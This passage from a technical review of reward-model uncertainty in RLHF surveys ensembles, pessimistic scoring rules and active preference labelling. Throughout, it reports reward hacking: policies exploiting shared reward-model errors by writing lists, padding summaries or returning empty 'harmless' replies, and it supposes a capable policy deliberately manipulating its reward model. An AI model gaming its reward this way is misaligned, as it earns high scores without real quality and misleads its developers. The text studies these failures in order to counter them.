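The most direct way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to use a full ensemble. Developers train several complete reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds, and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and the models' scores for one short reply about who created Superman varied widely.

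Some of this spread can be meaningless. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Two reward models could agree on every preference and still give scores five points apart. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres the scores around zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this step crucial and says developers often overlook it.

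Full ensembles also take a lot of memory, because every member must be available at once during reinforcement learning. One way to use less memory is to keep a single frozen language model, which turns a prompt and reply into an embedding, and train several small networks, or heads, that each compute a score from the embedding.

LoRA ensembles give each member its own adapter, so the members can also differ in how they represent the reply, but each adapter makes only a small change to the same model. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that their members were too similar. So they added a term to the training loss that favours adapters whose matrices point in different directions.

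A Bayesian last layer needs only one reward model. The score is $r = \theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the embedding and $\theta$ is a list of weights. The training pairs determine some of these weights more precisely than others. A matrix $H$ records how much the two replies in each pair differed along each direction of the embedding, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Suppose $H$ has the value 1,000 along a direction that tracks formality and 10 along a direction that tracks the use of lists. A reply whose embedding lies one unit along the formality direction has an uncertainty of 0.03. One that lies one unit along the list direction has an uncertainty of 0.32, because the data contains much less information about lists. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses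 a similar formula that can be added to an existing reward model. The paper's proof that the formula bounds the reward model's error assumes an infinitely wide network, so it gives a reason to try the formula on real models but doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for them.

An uncertainty estimate based on embeddings grows as a reply moves away from the training data, while the spread of an ensemble's scores may not. But the estimate doesn't account for flaws in the embeddings themselves. If a correct reply and a subtly wrong one have nearly the same embedding, they will get nearly the same score and uncertainty.

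All four methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty, not the spread caused by hidden context.

### Turning disagreement into a cautious score

The policy still needs one number to optimise. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ of an ensemble:

$$\text{mean: } \hat\mu \qquad\qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{variance rule: } \hat\mu - \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2$$

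The mean offers limited protection, since one member that greatly overrates a reply can pull the average up. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the reply. The variance rule subtracts a larger penalty when the members disagree more, and the developer chooses the penalty's strength $\lambda$.

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three are limits or approximations of a single formula. Imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of scores $p$ with another distribution $q$ to make the average as low as possible, but who pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The worst that the adversary can do is

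$$\tilde r = \min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the weights outweighs any gain to the adversary, so the result is the mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately $\hat\mu - \hat\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The approximation is exact when the scores are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient in the RLHF objective, so $\lambda$ no longer has to be chosen separately.

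Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, while all ten give a rival response a score of 1. The first response wins on the mean, 1.2 to 1, but loses on the minimum, −2 to 1. The table gives its score under the exact formula and the variance rule. The rival scores 1 under every rule because its ten scores are identical.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance rule |
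|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

The first response stays slightly ahead with $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%, and the rival wins under both rules.

The variance rule fails at $\beta = 0.25$, where it gives the response a score of −4.49 even though no reward model scored it below −2. A response that all ten models scored at −4 would have no variance and keep its score of −4, so it would rank above this one, which eight of the models scored favorably. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in earlier examples, the variance rule gives −13, while the exact formula gives −1.84.

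Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. They report no experiments, and their value for $\lambda$ is far from those that have worked in practice. In one reinforcement learning run, Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ with a KL coefficient of 0.01, where Hahami and colleagues' value would be 50. Hahami and colleagues allow that $\lambda$ needn't be tied to the KL coefficient and suggest that choosing it freely may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty. A developer would then still have to find $\lambda$ by experiment.

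Their derivation also shows that pessimism is a choice. Standard Bayesian averaging over the possible rewards, instead of guarding against the worst, flips the signs in the formula, so uncertainty raises the score. The first response would then get 1.78 at $\beta = 1$. The argument for pessimism is that training pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors.

### Do ensembles work in training?

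Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setting similar to that of Gao and colleagues, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. The researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

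In best-of-$n$ sampling, all three rules improved the final gold score over an average single reward model's, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. As $n$ increased to 12,500, the gold score never began to fall under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

The two cautious rules worked less well in reinforcement learning, where they reduced the decline but didn't stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that larger penalty also prevented much of the improvement. Caution seemed to work as intended. With noisy labels, disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule.

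This test favoured the cautious rules, because random label errors can skew each reward model differently, and the rules detect the resulting disagreement. Systematic errors, such as a bias towards length, would skew all the reward models in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that starting every reward model from the same pretrained model would make them too similar, so they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and which part of the pretraining data they saw. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

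The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more as the policy trained.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-$n$ sampling on Reddit post summarization, summaries chosen by a single three-billion-parameter reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with separate pretraining also had the fewest declines in quality. Taking the minimum of the members' scores did worse overall than the other ways of combining them, and taking the plain mean was usually the best or close to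 it.

The researchers evaluated these results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. When they instead used PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on that data, they found more reward hacking. An evaluator trained on the same preferences can share the reward models' errors and so fail to detect the hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for hacks that survived the ensemble:

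- **Helpfulness:** About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, lists made up about half of the policy's replies.
- **Summary quality:** Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries. After training, summaries were twice as long and copied much more of the original text.
- **Factual accuracy:** Summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

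Policies trained with the ensemble did much the same as policies trained with single members. The result for lists is especially worrying because the reward models all went wrong in the same way, even though the labels showed no overall preference for lists. Removing an obvious bias from the data would therefore not have helped. Because the reward models' scores agree, no rule for combining them can fix this either.

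Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. A lot of optimisation moves a policy far from that data.

### Which uncertainty estimates are best?

Most researchers who use reward uncertainty pick one method and evaluate only the final policy. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares the uncertainty estimates from four methods: small heads on a frozen model, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian last layer and dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of one model's final representation several times and measures how much the score changes.

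Each method gives every reply a range of plausible scores. If the ranges for two replies don't overlap, the prediction counts as confident. The main measure rewards confident predictions that match the human preference and penalises confident ones that don't, since a cautious rule would miss those errors. The researchers trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

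The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads and Bayesian last layers did much better on a model already trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs than on a general-purpose Qwen 3 model. This makes sense because these methods can't change the embeddings they receive. LoRA ensembles and dropout did better on the general-purpose models, since both also fine-tune the model itself. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which LoRA ensembles also resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

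The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but lost to small heads on UltraFeedback. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Earlier work typically started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that most of it could have done better with a different starting model.

It is unclear whether a better score on this test means less reward hacking. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates separately. Its test replies come from a fixed benchmark, so none come from a policy optimized against the reward model being tested. The recommended starting point, a reward model already trained on 26 million pairs, could also hide mistakes. If that model learned from the pairs that lists are good, every head built on it may inherit the error, and the heads will agree. Eisenstein and colleagues'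 results suggest that sharing this much training would make an ensemble less diverse, even if it makes each member more accurate.

### Training that takes uncertainty into account

Banerjee and colleagues leave the score alone and change the KL penalty. They multiply the penalty for each reply by the variance of its reward, so the policy stays closer to the reference model where the reward models disagree and can move more freely where they agree. The optimal policy is then

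$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

A reply with a score of 4 and a variance of 4 gets the same boost as one with a score of 1 and a variance of 1.

To test its reliability, they trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the variance-aware one, using an ensemble of ten reward models. A larger reward model scored 29% of the ordinary policies below the reference model, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The variance-aware policies' average reward was not clearly higher (0.34 versus 0.31, a difference that chance could explain).

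Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test six times with Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, using AI judges as the source of reward. The share of policies that ended up worse than the reference fell each time, in the best case from 36% to 7%. In three tests the drop was only five to seven percentage points. They report these smaller drops as statistically significant, but with 80 policies per group, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

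The tests with AI judges also provide little evidence about shared errors. The judge gave each reply a range of scores, training used a random score from that range, and the researchers defined the midpoint as the true score. The errors were therefore random and centred on the true score. Part of the benefit may come from a heavier penalty overall. In the algorithm as described, the ordinary method gives the KL term a weight of 1, while the new method uses the variance. A range of 20 points has a variance of 33, which would make the penalty 33 times as strong. Comparing the new method with a uniform penalty of similar strength would show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

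Zhang and colleagues address a different weakness. Lowering each reply's score separately can give a policy a lower score than any of the reward models would. Suppose one reward model gives reply A a score of 3 and reply B a score of 0, while another gives them 0 and 3. The minimum is 0 for both replies. But a policy that writes each reply half of the time averages 1.5 under either model, so its worst-case score is 1.5. If both models give a bland reply C a score of 1, the minimum rule ranks C above the mixture, although both models score the mixture higher.

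Their method, AdvPO, therefore looks for the single plausible reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. To avoid becoming too cautious, it also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference replies. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO reduced overoptimisation and improved on existing methods on Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries, including in evaluations involving people.

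### What caution costs

One drawback of ensembles is the computation they require. Running five full reward models takes about five times the memory of one. A developer could use that memory for a single larger model instead, which Gao and colleagues' results suggest would also reduce reward hacking. The two approaches can be combined, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when each reward model was about as large as the policy. For very large models, though, a Bayesian last layer is easier to run. LoRA ensembles save memory, but they still have to run every reply through every adapter.

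Penalizing uncertainty can also reduce quality, because it lowers the scores of unfamiliar replies relative to familiar ones. Lowering the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount would have no effect, since the policy only chooses between replies to that prompt. But an unusual, excellent explanation may score lower than a standard one because annotators never compared anything like it. A polite refusal could gain an advantage in the same way if the preference data contains many refusals and the reward models agree about them.

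The experiments give mixed evidence on how serious this is. Coste and colleagues saw no notable loss from combining a cautious rule with a small KL penalty, and Banerjee and colleagues found no change in average reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the most cautious rule, the minimum, did worse than the others. These results don't rule out a loss on rare kinds of request, because a drop there might not show up in the average.

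### Does it prevent hacking or delay it?

A cautious score can remove the incentive to exploit errors on which reward models disagree, but it has no effect on errors that they share. Eisenstein and colleagues show that policies still learn to exploit these shared errors.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning shows how a more robust reward model could delay the decline in gold score. The gold score peaks when $\log d = a/c - 1$. With $a = 1$ and $c = 0.3$, it peaks at 3.1, at a KL divergence of about 106. If a more robust reward model lowered $c$ to 0.25, it would peak at 5.0, at a KL divergence of about 403. That would be a large improvement in practice, and a developer who stopped before the peak would never see the decline. But the formula still predicts an eventual decline as long as $c$ is above zero. Coste and colleagues' best results, which combined a cautious rule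 with a KL penalty, are consistent with this. The rule lets the policy move further from its starting point before the gold score falls, and the penalty keeps it from moving too far.

Extrapolating from these studies to current systems is risky. The policies were small, and Gao and colleagues expected theirs to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves may not hold once models can do so. A capable policy could, for instance, learn which replies all members of an ensemble overrate, and the measured uncertainty for those replies would be low.

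New labels can correct shared errors if the annotators don't make the same mistake. If the policy has begun to answer everything with lists, annotators can compare those lists with ordinary replies, and a retrained reward model can learn that most of them are unhelpful. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the gold score by $c\,d\log k$. With $c = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would add 4.2 points to a score of 3.1. They assume, without testing it, that $a$ and $c$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

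## Can uncertainty show which data to collect, relabel or discard?

New labels can correct errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share, but labeling everything a policy writes is too expensive. One option is to label only the pairs for which the reward models' predictions are most uncertain, though whether this helps depends on the cause of the uncertainty.

Suppose an ensemble predicts which of two replies people will prefer. For one pair, every member gives reply A a 50% chance. For another, half of the members give A a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but a label teaches much more about the second. If member $k$ of $K$ predicts $p_k$ and the average is $\bar p$, the average information that a reliable label gives about which member is right equals the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty:

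$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is entropy. For the first pair this is $0.69 - 0.69 = 0$ nats, and for the second it is $0.69 - 0.20 = 0.49$. If the annotator picks A, the chance that the members favouring A are right rises from 50% to 95%.

The first pair may be a matter of taste, like the choice between Legoland and craft beer in San Diego, and one more vote would not settle it. The second suggests that the members lack information that an annotator has. Both readings can be wrong. If all the members share a frozen language model that doesn't distinguish the two replies, they may all predict 50% even if the choice isn't a matter of taste. The figure of 0.49 also assumes a reliable label, and it drops to 0.10 if a quarter of the labels are flipped at random.

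### Does choosing pairs beat picking them at random?

Active preference learning chooses which pairs to label by how much their labels should teach. It runs as a loop:

1. One or more models write several replies to each prompt.
2. The current reward model, or the policy itself, scores the replies. Many methods also estimate how uncertain each score is.
3. A selection rule picks the pairs to label.
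4. A person or an AI judge labels them.
5. The developer retrains the model on the new labels and starts again.

The loop is worthwhile only if it works better than labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether it does.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy trains on replies it generates during training. They used four models with up to seven billion parameters and took prompts from UltraFeedback and both halves of HH-RLHF. They first selected the prompts where the policy's replies had the highest entropy, then, among those, the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The labels came from a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) or a GPT-5 model. They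 used the same judge to measure how often the trained model beat its SFT version.

The table shows seven of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
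| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
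| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |

Random choice had a higher average win rate than selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Selection did better on the benchmarks in 16 combinations, often by less than a point.

The large drops come from runs in which the policy collapsed. In one example, Gemma trained on Beaver's labels wrote shorter and shorter replies to harmlessness prompts until all 16 sampled replies were empty. Its win rate still rose above 70%, because an empty reply is harmless. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may protect fragile models like this one, but the evidence is thin. Results vary so much between runs that most of the large average drops probably each come from a single collapsed run. The average fell by more than nine points in six combinations with random choice and three with selection,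 a difference that chance could easily produce. With Llama on UltraFeedback, the large drop occurred only with selection when DeBERTa was the judge, but only with random choice when Skywork was the judge.

Selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds random choice took on the same hardware. The extra time is hard to justify when a reward model supplies the labels almost for free. It would matter much less if each label needed a specialist doctor, whose time costs far more than three minutes of computing.

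Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the negative result applies to a particular rule. High entropy can mean that a prompt has many good answers, and a large gap in implicit reward means that the policy already strongly favours one reply. The rule doesn't measure disagreement between models, so it doesn't test the kind of uncertainty that came to 0.49 nats in the example above.

### The case for active selection

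In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report results as good as or better than those from standard datasets, using as little as one-sixth of the labelled pairs. They had 30 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model gave each reply a score and a range of plausible scores. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 replies, and a large Qwen model judged which was better. They retrained the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

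Four of the rules they compared use the ranges in different ways:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling looks for two strong replies. It draws a random score from each reply's range, takes the reply with the highest draw, then repeats the process for the second reply.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) does the same for the first reply but takes the lowest draw for the second.
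- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, using the top of one reply's range and the bottom of the other's.

The researchers used each rule's dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points and the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the chosen replies. The DPO column averages results on four benchmarks that cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality.

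| Selection rule | Gain from DPO | Gain as reward model | Score of preferred reply | Score of rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Judge all 30, take best and worst | 11.1 | 31.8 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
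| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

InfoMax makes the most direct use of uncertainty, and it did worse than random choice in DPO. It mostly picked replies from small, older models, whose quality is hardest to predict. Double Thompson sampling found excellent replies, but pairs of excellent replies gave DPO little to learn from. The two rules that favor pairs with a large gap in quality did far better. A model trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a full dataset chosen without active selection.

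A large part of the advantage over random choice comes from AlpacaEval 2, the test of general quality. Without that test, DRTS leads by 4.7 points instead of 8.1. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains from DPO were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still well ahead of random choice. But the gains for the reward model fell to 27.7 for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from random pairs.

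The training algorithm matters too. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, training on random pairs gained 16.6 points, more than any rule in the table did with DPO. DRTS beat random pairs by only 1.5 points with SimPO and by 3.5 points with IPO, another alternative. A developer with a large set of random pairs might therefore gain more by changing the algorithm than by choosing the pairs.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed. The last row of the table follows the delta learning recipe, which always prefers the larger model's reply. It used no labels or uncertainty estimates and still did best in DPO, although it produced a poor reward model. The comparison doesn't include a rule that simply takes the replies with the highest and lowest predicted scores, so it can't show whether the ranges add anything to the scores.

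The one-sixth figure also leaves out some labels, because the ensemble's heads sit on a reward model already trained on other preference data. In a specialised field with no such model, where labels cost the most, the early selections would be much less reliable.

### Do the candidate replies explain the conflict?

Oh and colleagues drew all the candidate replies for each prompt from one small policy, so the replies were probably similar in quality, with no large gap to select for. Melikidze and colleagues applied their selection rules to replies from some of the best and worst open models available. They tested how much this range of models mattered by running DRTS on smaller pools.

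| Models that wrote the replies | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |

Most of the benefit disappeared without the weaker models. Random choice among all 30 models had gained 4.6 points, more than careful selection among the 15 largest. The range of quality among the candidates therefore seems to explain much of the conflict.

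The test is inconclusive because it didn't compare selection with random choice within each smaller pool. Selection might still beat random pairs among the 15 largest models, even if both do poorly. The studies also measured gaps differently. Oh and colleagues' rule used the policy's implicit reward, which may measure quality poorly early in training, while DRTS used a reward model chosen for its accuracy. Running both DRTS and random choice on a single policy's replies would distinguish between the two explanations.

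Generating the varied pool's 30 replies per prompt took an estimated 600 GPU hours, compared with 32 for the selection loop. Replies from other models also may not show the faults that the policy develops during training. For online training, random pairs of the policy's own replies seem a sensible default until a selection rule shows a clear benefit.

### Should annotators label near-ties or clear differences?

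Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling near-ties. Their goal is a reward model that puts every pair in the right order. If the estimated difference in reward is $\hat m$ and its margin of error is $D$, their simpler method labels the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |\hat m|$$

This value is how far the margin of error must shrink before the order is clear. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 with a margin of 1.5, and another has 0.1 with a margin of 0.4. The first pair's true difference lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so its order is already clear, and its value is $-0.5$. The second pair could go either way and has a value of $0.3$. Zhao and Jun would therefore label the second pair, while a rule based only on the margin of error would label the first.

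The saving can be large in theory. Take 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a true difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A rule based only on the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly until it has settled the hardest pair, which takes on the order of $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

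To test the rule, they used it to choose labels from HH-RLHF, 50 at a time, and trained a simple reward model on a frozen Gemma model's embeddings. Over 50 runs, this reward model predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on labels chosen by five other methods, including random choice. It also picked better replies from sets of eight, as judged by two larger reward models, though some of these differences were within the margin of error. They did not go on to train a policy with the reward model.

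Labelling only near-ties can work poorly. In a simulation with 60 easy and 40 hard pairs, a rule that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated difference did much worse than the other methods. The hard pairs all resembled one another, so their labels gave information about the same feature and little about the rest. The margin of error in Zhao and Jun's formula helps prevent this.

A more basic objection is that some near-ties aren't worth settling. A reward difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer one reply, and without help from similar pairs it would take about 1,500 votes to be confident which one. Choosing the wrong reply would lower the reward by only 0.1. If opinion is evenly split, no number of votes will settle the order, which is why the theory assumes there are no exact ties. The goal of ordering every pair correctly also gives a trivial difference in tone the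 same importance as a dangerous mistake.

Pairs with a large gap between the replies are more useful for DPO than for training a reward model. When a reward model is already 95% sure which reply is better, the label will agree with it 19 times out of 20, so the model learns very little about the order from the label. DPO can still learn a lot from the contrast between the two replies. This would explain why InfoMax gave poor results in DPO but produced a decent reward model. However, that reward model beat the one trained on randomly chosen pairs by 1.9 points, just under the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful.

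A developer who wants large gaps between paired replies may need few labels, since a good reward model can predict most of them. Checking a sample might be enough. But the check should cover more than which reply is better, because pairing replies from strong and weak models can also teach other differences between them, as happened with sycophancy in Olmo 3.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

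Uncertainty can also determine which model judges a pair of responses. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) combines a fast reward model with a slow AI judge that reasons before it answers. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors despite a polished style, a leading reward model chose correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct 78.9% of the time, but using such a judge for every comparison would make reinforcement learning far too slow.

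Their reward model reads both replies together and estimates the difference in reward, $g$. It then divides this by an uncertainty $u$:

$$p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers representing the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training data covers well. $u$ is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and grows as pairs become less similar. With $g = 2$, the model gives its choice a probability of 88% if $u = 1$ but only 73% if $u = 2$. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the AI judge decides instead.

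The reward model handles pairs with $g$ near zero and a low $u$. It was trained on many similar pairs and predicts that people are divided, so a more capable judge would only add another opinion.

During training, the policy writes several replies to each prompt, and the algorithm rewards each reply according to its average lead over the others. Four replies make six pairs, and perhaps one or two of these go to the judge. Xu and colleagues found that, for the same number of judge calls, sending uncertain pairs gave more accurate preferences and better policies than sending random ones.

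This helps with unfamiliar replies, but a bias that the reward model learned from plenty of data, such as a preference for length, doesn't trigger a call to the judge.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar weakness in a method that divides labelling between the model and an oracle, a source of labels assumed to be correct. The model solves each maths or physics problem several times. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred reply, and one with the rarest answer becomes the rejected reply. If the most common answer is common enough, the model's label can be kept. Otherwise, the pair is a candidate for the oracle.

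A model can repeat the same wrong answer every time, so CoAct also sends the oracle some pairs on which the model was consistent. It picks the problems whose hidden states are furthest from those of problems the oracle has already confirmed. This assumes that consistent errors are more likely on unfamiliar problems, which seems reasonable, but the method would miss consistent errors on familiar ones.

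Four rounds of CoAct raised the average accuracy of two models by 13.25 percentage points on the school maths set GSM8K, 8.19 on the harder MATH set and 13.16 on the physics problems. On GSM8K, one model rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% when the oracle labelled random pairs and 39.4% with the best of the other selection rules. On MATH, the same model scored 8.5% after the first round, below the 11.4% from random selection. CoAct also trains on its own labels and on new problems that the model writes, so its lead doesn't come from selection alone.

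The paper includes a theorem on when the model's labels help. With $N_o$ correct oracle labels and $N_{ai}$ model labels, of which a share $\epsilon$ are wrong, adding the model's labels reduces the policy's shortfall from the best possible by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_{ai}(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

With 1,000 oracle labels and 9,000 model labels, the factor is about 2.1 if 20% of the model's labels are wrong and 1.2 if 40% are. The theorem assumes random errors, but the consistent errors that CoAct looks for are systematic. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't work for dating advice.

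### Why an uncertain pair may be worth keeping

A developer can also train on all the preference pairs, rather than choosing among them, and use uncertainty to weight each one in the loss. A pair with a weight of 0.2 has a fifth of the usual effect. Melikidze and colleagues cite a 2025 method that uses uncertainty to estimate the quality of each preference and weights it accordingly.

Whether uncertainty should lower or raise a pair's weight depends on its cause. Pairs that annotators labeled carelessly deserve less weight, but pairs on a topic the model has rarely seen deserve more, because the model needs to learn more from them. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 pairs involve a user who hints at having taken an overdose. If each is given a weight of 0.2 because the model is uncertain about it, the 50 pairs count as only ten. The model then learns little about such conversations and stays uncertain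 about them, so similar pairs get a low weight in the next round too.

Discarding uncertain pairs carries the same risk, but to a greater degree. The preferred reply can get a low score for quite different reasons, and asking five new annotators often reveals the reason when the score alone doesn't.

| Cause | Example | Likely votes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The board-game reply to the dating question | 5–0 against the label | Correct it |
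| Divided opinion | Two sets of tips for San Diego | 3–2 either way | Record the split |
| A difficult comparison | A clumsy true answer preferred to a polished false one | 5–0 for the label | Keep it and collect more like it |

A filter that drops all three kinds loses the last two. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one answer to a type of question and 20% prefer the other. A reward model trained on all the labels learns to score the majority's answer 1.4 points higher. If the filter removes half of the minority's labels because they contradict the model's predictions, the majority's share of the labels rises to 89%, and a reward model trained on them learns a gap of 2.1 points. The next filter, using this new model, will flag the remaining minority labels with more confidence.

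Safety data is especially vulnerable to filters that discard uncertain examples. The clearest cases, such as a request for help with a burglary, are easy to score, so any filter keeps them. Cases near the boundary, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is lethal, are rare and look uncertain. A model most needs examples of these cases, both to avoid helping someone cause harm and to avoid refusing the nurse.

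Relabelling has limits too. If 20% of people hold a minority view, five random annotators will all choose the majority view about a third of the time. Five annotators without the relevant knowledge may also all prefer a false answer if it is polished enough, and relabelling would then turn a correct label into a wrong one. For difficult comparisons, more votes from the same people can't replace better annotators.

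### Recording votes instead of a winner

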